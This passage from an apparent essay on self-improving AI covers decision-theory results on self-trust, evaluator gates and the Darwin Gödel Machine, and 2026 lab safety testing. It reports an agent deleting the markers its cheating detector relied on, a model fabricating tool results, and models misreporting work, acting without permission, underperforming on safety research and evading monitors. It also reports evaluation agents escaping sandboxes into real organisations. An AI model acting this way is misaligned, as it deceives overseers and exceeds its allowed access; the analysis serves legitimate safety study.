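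UDT 1.0 makes each decision only when it comes up, but the button game shows that it may have reason to modify itself. If it expects to press red on its second turn, then pressing red now is worth $5 and pressing green is worth nothing. Pressing green while forcing itself to press green again would earn $10. To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume that whenever some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also rates each action from that policy at least as highly as its own action. UDT 1.0 then has no reason to modify itself. But this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the agent trusts its decisions only on the assumption that they are already well coordinated.

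In a further theorem, UDT 1.0 reasons about its own decision procedure. Each self-modification can now force only one response, which must be to a different observation and cannot be another self-modification. Suppose m is an action today that would force the agent to do b tomorrow. Each option in the table has an expected utility at least as high as that of the option above it.

| Option | Compared with the line above | Why |
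|---|---|---|
| Do m today, which forces b tomorrow | – | – |
| Only pretend to do m today, and do b tomorrow anyway | Equal | A finer version of fairness |
| Do the best pair of actions for today and tomorrow, with no self-modification today | At least as good | This pair is the best available |
| Do the best action today, and tomorrow "whatever belongs to the best pair" | At least as good | "Faith in Joint Argmax" |
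| Do the best action today, and tomorrow "whatever scores best on its own" | Equal | The agent is certain that the two descriptions pick out the same action |
| Do the best action today, with nothing specified about tomorrow | Equal | The agent knows that it always does whatever scores best |

The self-modification is therefore no better than the best ordinary action. From the fourth line onward, the agent knows its later action only by a description, so the argument is consistent with Vinge's principle, unlike the theorem for UDT 1.1.

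The argument depends mostly on an assumption called "Faith in Joint Argmax". ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest score.) Suppose the water company's program estimates that crews sent along the coast road tomorrow would mend eight leaks, and that no other route would do better. The assumption requires the program to expect at least eight repairs from tomorrow's choice, before it knows what that choice will be. If it expected only seven because tomorrow's calculation might go wrong, it would do better to commit now to the coast road.

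Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call it almost a violation of Vinge's principle. The agent does not need to predict its action, but it must estimate the action's value to be at least as high as it would if it could predict the action. A chess player can have good general reasons to expect a strong move without being able to put an exact value on it.

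They also regard the limits on self-modification as severe. They expect that they can relax these limits, though perhaps not completely for agents that learn from experience. An agent cannot observe all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time, so it cannot learn by trial whether the change was good. An appendix proves the same conclusion from a simpler pair of assumptions, but they prefer the version above. They describe all these results as sketches.

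Two further difficulties arise for a seed AI. Under fairness, a rewrite that led to the same actions with half the computing time could not raise expected utility, so this model removes a common reason for self-improvement. The theorem for UDT 1.0 also uses one set of beliefs and one utility function throughout. Like the Gödel machine's optimality theorem, it therefore holds even if the developers chose the wrong utility function.

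### An updateless agent that is still thinking

The theorems also require the agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest that the probabilities described by Christiano and his co-authors could keep such reasoning consistent. No computer could produce those probabilities, so Demski and colleagues would like to use logical induction, in which the agent has not finished working out what follows from its beliefs. They call this computational uncertainty.

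Logical induction is difficult to combine with updateless decision theory (UDT) because UDT relies on the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's original beliefs are close to arbitrary. An agent that always did what its earliest self would have wanted might act on nonsensical beliefs.

A variant of counterfactual mugging suggests a solution. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and you see some practice tosses first. If Omega bases its payment only on what you would do after seeing those tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the chance of heads, h, and pays if 100(1 − h) > 10h, or h < 10/11. If Omega instead averages over what you would do after every possible series of practice tosses, UDT 1.1 ignores the tosses and always pays. So an updateless agent still learns from evidence when ignoring it would bring no advantage. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of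 its own thinking in the same way, so that bad early beliefs would do less harm.

They do not yet know how to achieve this. It is unclear what would count as an observation when an agent learns something only by thinking longer. They propose using the agent's entire list of current prices, but on any given day, a statement that records all those prices is too long to have a meaningful price of its own. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat added rules for such long statements, under which each change of prices counts as an ordinary response to new evidence. The rules still permit an agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, although prices do change.

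Demski had already worked with Martín Soto on a version of UDT for logical inductors in 2023. *Understanding Trust* says that the result was "not a very good one" and led to no theorem about self-trust. Soto suggested, among other things, that an agent that believes a statement about all numbers should believe it just as strongly about each particular number, even when the resulting sentence is very long. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some combination of such rules would let UDT 1.0 work with computational uncertainty, which could lead to a more realistic theorem, though they expect even that to be "woefully unrealistic".

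## Testing each candidate before it replaces the current version

A self-improving system can also test each candidate and install it only if the results are good enough. This doesn't require a proof that the candidate reasons soundly, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. But each decision is only as reliable as the test results, and a candidate may be able to interfere with those.

### A fixed part that judges the rest

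In *GOLEM* (2014), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a design that might keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. He argued for this informally but did not prove it. He had already described the parts of such a design in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). The title comes from a friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who would watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals.

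| Part | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator (the "parent") | Scores each possible future by how well it meets the goal | No |
| Operating Program | Chooses the system's actions | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for new programs | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a candidate is to lead to each possible future | Yes |
| Tester | Checks how well a candidate Predictor would have forecast the recorded past | No |
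| Metaprogram | Selects the best Searcher, Predictor and Operating Program found so far, and divides the computing time | No |

The Metaprogram installs the Operating Program with the highest expected score. Suppose the Goal Evaluator at the water company counts mended leaks, and the current program mends six a day. If the Predictor gives a candidate an 80 per cent chance of mending nine a day and a 20 per cent chance of mending one, its expected score is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4, so the Metaprogram installs it.

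This procedure doesn't require anyone to know the candidate's outcome preferences. If the Predictor predicts that a candidate with function B (reports closed) will edit the database and leave every pipe leaking, the Goal Evaluator gives that future a score of 0. Getting the right prediction is difficult because the Tester evaluates Predictors against past records, and in the past no program could edit the database. A Predictor could match those records perfectly and still be wrong about a candidate with new options. If the prediction claim is right, the Predictor also cannot predict everything a more capable candidate would do.

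Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep both its architecture and its goal. The conjecture assumes that the Goal Evaluator does its job correctly, that nobody tampers with the hardware, and that the goal includes preserving the architecture. He had only part of a proof when he published the post. When a reader worried that the system might reward itself without doing anything useful, Goertzel replied that it could do so only by changing the architecture or the Goal Evaluator, which the theorem would rule out.

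If the Goal Evaluator were built the same way, it would need another evaluator to set its goals, which Goertzel calls the "Chinese Grandparent". The series has to end somewhere, perhaps with a person or a fixed piece of code. He suspected that preserving a goal would be fairly easy if a few parts were kept fixed, and that the hard problem was updating the goal to fit a changing world without losing the goal's spirit. One option was to let a computer combine many people's judgements. But a superhuman AI would also change what those people wanted, so the goals would still drift unpredictably.

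Goertzel considered the original Gödel machine infeasible. His own design could use ordinary search methods that come without guarantees, though he did not know how strong the assumptions about them would have to be to prove an interesting theorem. His later paper, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), aims to preserve certain critical properties through upgrades that earlier versions could not have foreseen. It also considers goals that change in a moderated way.

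### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system that replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The system consists of coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code. The model's parameters never change, so an agent can change only the code around the model, such as its tools, its instructions and the order of its steps.

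The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round then proceeded as follows:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Every agent had some chance, but those with high scores and few offspring had a better one.
2. The parent analysed the logs of its own test results and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent wrote the feature into its own code, which produced a new agent.
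4. The new agent attempted ten coding tasks, and more if it did well.
5. The new agent entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

The system went through 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of tasks in several programming languages. Improvements included a tool for replacing specific text in a file and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

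| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
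| SWE-bench, with o3-mini in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The last four rows matter most for judging whether the agents had really improved, because they show gains on a benchmark or with a language model that was not used to evolve the agent. The gains varied in size, and the agent evolved on Polyglot improved by only 4.5 percentage points on SWE-bench.

Scores on small samples are also noisy. With 50 tasks, chance typically moves a score by about seven points, and choosing the best of many agents favours those that were lucky, much as in Goodhart's Curse. This may be why the best Polyglot agent's score fell from 38.0 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the first agent's hardly changed.

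Zhang and colleagues also made two comparison runs for each benchmark. In one, the first agent wrote all the changes instead of its improved successors, and the gains came early and then tapered off. The other had no archive. Each change built on the latest version that could still edit code, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system did better than both on both benchmarks. This suggests that the agents had become better at solving the test problems and also at modifying code, and the second improvement is part of what separates a seed AI from a program that merely speeds up.

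The archive helped because its entry requirement was lenient. A new agent could enter with a lower score than its parent, and the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two such drops. A rule that admitted only improvements would have rejected versions from which the best agent descended.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The best agent it produced matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but not the leading commercial systems. The agents could not change the method of choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues left that possibility for later work, partly because it could require far more computing.

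### An agent that defeated its own test

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in the language model. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool's output without using the tool. For example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect when the model imitated a tool instead of using one, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text were therefore imitations. An agent received up to one point for avoiding such imitations, and up to one more if the model then used tools in every call. Each agent attempted only three tasks, because the fault was likely to recur if it occurred at all.

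After 150 rounds, the second-best agent, number 96, had an average score of 1.67. Its ancestors had tried several ways to solve the problem, such as deleting reports of tools that the model had not used. Agent 114 had a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line. But it had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector had no markers to find even if the model invented tool results.

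The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found more of this kind of cheating when the code was visible. Hiding the detector's code was not enough, because part of the measurement still ran in code that the agents could edit. Goertzel's design puts the evaluator outside the system for this reason. The archive preserved every change, so the researchers could trace how agent 114 had obtained its score.

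### Related self-modifying agents

The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes several related systems, including a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It changes how the search chooses agents by using a measure based on clades, where a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Suppose agent X solves 50 per cent of the tasks but its descendants average 40, while agent Y solves 35 per cent and its descendants average 55. Y may be the better agent to modify, even though X performs better today. The clade measure is closer to the original Gödel machine's standard, which counts everything a rewrite leads to.

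Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem, without waiting for the next round of a separate search. Gödel Agent also replaces parts of its own program while running. Testing a version beforehand covers less in these cases, because the program that finishes a task may differ from the one that passed the test.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Gödel Agent with Hyperagents, a 2026 system that came partly from the same line of work as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both systems can change the procedure they use to modify themselves, and both showed gains in more than one field. This brings them nearer to the definition of a seed AI and makes it more important to know which part of the system nobody can edit. Agent 114 defeated its test by changing a few lines of logging code, and an agent that can rewrite more of the improvement process may have more ways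 to defeat its tests.

### Why no gate can accept exactly the real improvements

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate that always halts with a decision can judge every candidate correctly, even if it is tamper-proof and as capable as a program can be. Such a gate may be sound, accepting only real improvements, or complete, accepting all of them, but not both.

For the proof, let a program's true score J be 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise J is 0. Assume that V is a gate that is both sound and complete. Let the current program, p, simply output 0, so J(p) = 0. The candidate q contains the gate's code and a description of its own code, and it works like this:

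```
program q:
    decision = V(p, q)
    if decision = accept: output 0
    if decision = reject: output 1
```

The gate always halts, so it must either accept or reject q. If it accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If it rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the gate is not complete. Both cases contradict the assumption, so it is false.

The candidate q resembles program D, which did not do what its predictor predicted, except that q is bad if the gate accepts it and good if the gate rejects it. The proof also works for any other score that depends only on what a program does and gives some program a higher value than another. The candidate then copies the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts it and the higher-scoring one if not.

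A real pipeline only needs to find one good change, not classify every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues show that no procedure can always find one, either. Suppose a search procedure must pick an improvement from a list whenever the list contains one, and may read the code that generates the list. The list can begin with a candidate that runs the search procedure, outputs 0 if the procedure picks that candidate, and outputs 1 otherwise. Every other entry is a copy of p. If the procedure picks the first candidate, that candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement, but if the procedure picks a copy of p or nothing, the first candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement the procedure missed.

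Letting the gate decide randomly does not help. Suppose a gate flips coins and is wrong about each candidate at most a third of the time. Because it always halts, a computer could run it on every possible series of coin flips and take the majority decision. This would produce a gate that uses no coins and is never wrong, which the theorem rules out.

Keeping the gate secret may prevent anyone from writing the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists. The system proposing changes may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones. The theorem covers only fully automatic procedures, so it doesn't apply to gates that rely on human judgment, and it doesn't establish whether that judgment would be correct.

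Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques are classical and describe their first theorem as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add the result about searching and an explicit candidate that exploits the gate, and they have had the main theorems checked in Lean. The results concern the worst case, so a gate could still be right about every change that a particular system ever proposes.

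### What a gate misses if it demands proof

A gate can be sound if it gives up completeness. A gate that rejects every change is sound but useless. The original Gödel machine does better by accepting a change only with a proof that the new program scores higher. If its proof system is sound, every change it accepts is an improvement.

Such a gate must miss some real improvements. To see why, let r be a program that always outputs 1, so J(r) = 1. Replacing a program p with r is a real improvement exactly when p does not output 1. Now suppose every real improvement had a proof that the gate would accept. For any program p, we could then do two things at once:

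- run p and see whether it outputs 1;
- go through all possible proofs, looking for one that replacing p with r is an improvement.

Suppose every real improvement had an acceptable proof. If p outputs 1, the run will eventually show this. If it does not, the replacement is a real improvement, so the search will eventually find a proof. Doing both would therefore be a general method for deciding whether any program outputs 1. By Rice's theorem, no such method exists, so some real improvements have no acceptable proof.

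The gate misses infinitely many cases. If it missed only finitely many, we could list them and check the list alongside the proofs, which would give us the method that is impossible.

The missed improvements in this construction involve replacing programs that run forever but cannot be proved to do so. A developer might never encounter such a case, and the argument does not show how many of these improvements anyone would want. For a real Gödel machine, the more immediate obstacle is probably the time needed to find proofs that do exist.

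### Time limits and short lists

Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting what the gate has to check. The gate runs each program for at most T steps and gives it the bounded score J_T, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within that time. The number of candidates is also fixed, and the time for generating each one is limited. The gate can then test them all and pick the first that scores higher than the current program. If T is a million and there are 50 candidates, running them and the current program takes at most 51 million steps.

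Within its limits, this gate picks a candidate if and only if the candidate raises J_T. The self-referential candidate is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the gate to compute the gate's decision, and the gate may itself run programs for T steps each. The candidate therefore cannot finish within T steps, and its bounded score is 0.

The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts. Moser and colleagues also extend the guarantee to programs that act in an environment over a fixed number of steps. They assume that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that a computer can calculate the probabilities and rewards exactly as fractions. A water company would struggle to meet that last condition, since it would need the exact probability of every burst pipe.

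The guarantee covers only the bounded score, J_T. A program that gives the right answer one step too late has a bounded score of 0, even though its true score is 1.

### Five updates that halve the true score

That gap can grow with repeated updates. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which every update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. The true score is how many of ten tasks a program eventually solves, and the measured score is how many it solves before the time limit.

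The first version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for any of them to count. Each later version is fast at one more task from one end of the list and, in exchange, no longer solves one from the other end.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After one update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
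| After two updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After three updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After four updates | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After five updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate applies its standard correctly, and none of the programs tries to deceive it. Each update is an improvement under the time limit, but that limit prevents the gate from detecting the loss.

Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer time limit, which would count the slow solutions. Developers would have to include earlier versions in that test, because the final version solves five tasks under either limit, and testing it alone would give no sign that anything had gone wrong. It is also unknown how fast the scores could diverge if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

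Few developers would start with a program that fails every timed test, but the same trade-off could occur on a smaller scale whenever a benchmark rewards speed. At the water company, a scheduling program might become faster at handling ordinary leaks by dropping the long calculation it needs for a burst main.

### Changes that destroy the ability to learn

A gate may also fail to measure whether a program can still learn. The 2025 paper *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* proves that an agent that changes itself to perform better can lose the ability to learn something it could have learned before. The usual guarantees of learning theory still hold after self-modification only if a single fixed limit applies to the capacity of every model the agent might adopt, where capacity is roughly the variety of patterns a model can fit.

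A standard calculation shows why capacity matters. Suppose the water company's program has records of 1,000 pipes and is choosing a rule to predict which pipes will burst. If it chooses from a set of N rules, then with 95 per cent confidence, the error rate of every rule on new pipes is within the following distance of its error rate on the records:

√(ln(40N) / 2,000)

With 1,000 rules, the distance is about 7 percentage points, so a rule that does well on the records will probably do well on new pipes. If the program rewrites itself so that it can choose from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, enough to match every possible pattern of bursts among the 1,000 pipes, the distance rises to 59 points. One of those rules will fit the records perfectly, even if it has only memorised them and does no better than guessing on a new pipe.

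A test that measured accuracy on the same records would accept the rewrite, because the larger set of rules always contains one that fits them at least as well. The paper therefore combines the performance test with a limit on capacity. Testing on new data can expose a rule that fits only the old data, but it does not by itself restore the guarantee, because a system that keeps choosing changes by their results on the new data may eventually overfit that data too.

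### A better score with different preferences

All these gates measure performance, and a candidate can perform better while ranking outcomes differently. Suppose the water company's present program has function A (leaks mended) and mends six leaks a day in a simulation. A candidate has function B (reports closed) and a better route planner. The simulation does not include access to the database, so the candidate can close reports only by getting pipes mended, and it mends seven. A gate that requires more mended leaks accepts it, but the next version with access to the database will close reports without getting the pipes mended.

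The mathematical results do not remove this problem. The true score in Moser and colleagues depends only on what a program does. That score could cover what the program does when it has access to the database, and then replacing function A with function B would count as a loss. But someone would have to include that situation in the score, and the gate would have to test it.

A cheating result also does not directly reveal an agent's preferences. The experiment does not establish that Agent 114 wanted a high score, because an accidental change that removed the markers would have earned the same perfect score. Selection by score favours any change that raises the score, whether or not any agent prefers outcomes with higher scores.

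The Darwin Gödel Machine is an easier case than a seed AI that retrains itself. All its versions use the same frozen language model, so any preferences stored in the model's parameters stay the same, though new instructions could still bring out different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues hope that later systems will rewrite their own training code and produce new language models. Each candidate could then learn different preferences, which coding benchmarks are not designed to detect.

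The researchers ran every agent in a sandbox with strict time limits and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. These precautions let developers learn from a candidate before it can do much damage, as long as it cannot get out of the sandbox. They weaken T6 in the testing claim, the premise that the successor may be hard to correct once it is running, more than they weaken T5, the premise that only running it can settle what it prefers. Developers still have to run the candidate, but they can do so where it is easier to stop.

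Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding safety to the tests, and perhaps making one part of the system impossible to modify, so that this part could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Its role would be much the same as that of Goertzel's Goal Evaluator. At the water company, it might compare closed reports with the pipes an inspector had found mended. Somebody would have to think of that check before a candidate got access to the database.

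## How AI laboratories tested models that help build their successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a language model but left the model unchanged. By 2026, AI laboratories were using language models for part of the work of making new ones. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in September that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, so Claude was not fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

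*Research acceleration* (2026), by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour its researchers worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

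These figures are also self-reported. OpenAI, which relied on an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, calls the measurements preliminary. They are good evidence that models do a growing share of the work, but weaker evidence of how much faster the next model arrives, because computing power and human judgement also limit the pace.

### Automated research without a self-rewriting agent

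A program that rewrites itself has to propose a change, decide whether it is good, and install it. At the laboratories, models propose many of the changes, while people make most of the decisions. OpenAI writes that its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

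Anthropic distinguishes this from a system that improves itself without people. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three scenarios that the company published in June. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, which Anthropic thinks it is in, models do far more of the work while people still direct it. Only the third involves full recursive self-improvement.

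The engineer Eric Drexler had argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI development could be automated and advance rapidly without a self-modifying agent. Development involves many tasks, such as preparing data, proposing designs, training models and testing them. A separate system could do each task and stop once it had delivered a result. Better results would lead to better tools, which would speed up the next round, so the technology would improve itself even though no single system had that aim. Drexler did not claim that a self-modifying agent was impossible.

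If people keep approving each new model, the prediction claim applies more to them than to the models, since they must approve a system without knowing everything it will choose. The testing claim is unaffected because it concerns what developers can learn and when.

Laboratories in 2026 fit Drexler's description only partly. No model had the authority to train and install its own replacement, but the laboratories gave many of the tasks to the same general-purpose models instead of separate narrow tools. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement on the company's own scale. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes a warning from OpenAI's documentation that a model doing research could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Such work might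 look ordinary and do no immediate harm but still compromise the safety measures for later models.

A model can therefore influence its successor without the power to install one, and its influence begins when staff start using it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards for High capabilities before deployment, but during development only at the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied mainly to models the company had released, and to internal use only in some cases. A test just before release could come months after the model began helping with research.

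### Tests that stopped a release

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests showed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The details come from a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

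This is evidence in favour of testing, because the tests distinguished between two versions of a model and the company acted on the result, even though that meant giving up a release. However, the model showed this fault while it was being watched, and tests catch that kind of fault most easily.

OpenAI kept the model and hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning to produce later members of the GPT-6 family. Whether the next candidate is safer depends on what the further training changes. Suppose half of all candidates have a hidden fault, and a test passes every sound candidate and 20 per cent of the faulty ones. One in six of the candidates that pass will be faulty. If further training leaves the fault in place but teaches faulty candidates to pass 80 per cent of the time, that share rises to four in nine.

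OpenAI has some evidence that retraining can do better than that. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It found that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, and it restored limited access.

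OpenAI's explanation is close to Yudkowsky's point about drawing balls from two barrels. A test is most useful when its situations resemble later use, including in length. A model that works for longer also has more chances to do something unwanted. But the developers learned which situations to test by running the model. T5, the premise that only running a successor can settle what tests leave open, held here in a mild form, because the failures appeared in use but OpenAI could still withdraw the model and correct it.

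### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on a study that was mainly about a method for training models not to act covertly. In September 2025, they reported that the method had cut the rate of covert actions in tests of OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. They also reported that, over one training run, the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under test had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. Awareness of being tested made covert actions less likely, so part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

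Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it does not recognise as tests, and never in those it does.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour rate in tests | Expected failures in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98% | 9.8 |
| 20.6% | 0.79% | 7.9 |
| 90% | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1 |

At the 2025 recognition rate of 20.6 per cent, developers would still see most of the problem if recognition is unrelated to how tempting a situation is. Under that assumption, the tests become nearly useless only when the model recognises almost all of them. If it recognises mainly the situations in which it would misbehave, the tests lose their value at a much lower recognition rate. The 2025 figure also leaves out any recognition that the model did not write down.

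In documentation that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. thezvi takes this as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, but the scores would also be similar if the two models behaved alike.

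A model might behave better in tests because training rewarded good behavior in situations that looked similar. This would not require a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop.

### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes worked badly on safety and alignment tasks, for example by abandoning solutions that worked or reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then tested it on pairs of matching coding tasks, one described as safety research and the other as capabilities work. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16 per cent on those described as capabilities work. Also telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

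In most of the original sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. People noticed it because the work was poor.

The researchers have no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Their simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as dubious but does not openly refuse them. The motive matters less than usual to developers, because a model that is worse at safety research than at capabilities research could delay the work on checking its successors either way. One test on coding tasks doesn't establish how large that effect is in practice, but it gives developers a way to measure it in the next model.

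### Tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI tests its models in sandboxes, as the Darwin Gödel Machine researchers did. In July 2026, its agents escaped the test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

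OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The evaluation did show what the models could do before anyone relied on them, as intended, but it affected an outside company in the process.

The models were still correctable. OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments and later restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run while it tested smaller ones for evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). T6, the premise that a capable successor may be hard to correct, did not come true in this case. But the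 incident weakens the argument that running a candidate in a sandbox is a safe way to gather evidence.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. New restrictions on that model began on 7 August. In the following week, OpenAI gave 59.2 per cent less computing power to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models. But it gave 17.2 per cent more to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction. Restricting one model therefore did little to reduce total training, and a laboratory could keep developing a different successor in the meantime.

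In another incident in September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed this training, with the models cut off from the internet, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

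### Moving the tests earlier

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. OpenAI regularly has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes so that engineers can find the gaps. This tests the sandboxes against today's best attackers, but the next model may be better at escaping than any of them.

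The review before internal use matters most for a model that helps with research, because even if it is never released, it can write code and run experiments for its successor. In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that some unreleased models were more capable than any public one and harder to control in internal tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that the companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratory. Anthropic said that doing so would not remove the risks.

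OpenAI also wants developers to justify continuing a training run, not only releasing the resulting model. Safety-critical industries such as aviation already use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to deploy and to develop, which includes training it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

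The procedure goes roughly as follows, according to the journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team writes an argument covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors the run.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
3. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any of them can veto the run.
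4. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, the company pauses every run that depends on it.

The guidelines also say developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which a training run must not continue, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should also keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good could learn to hide what the monitors are meant to find.

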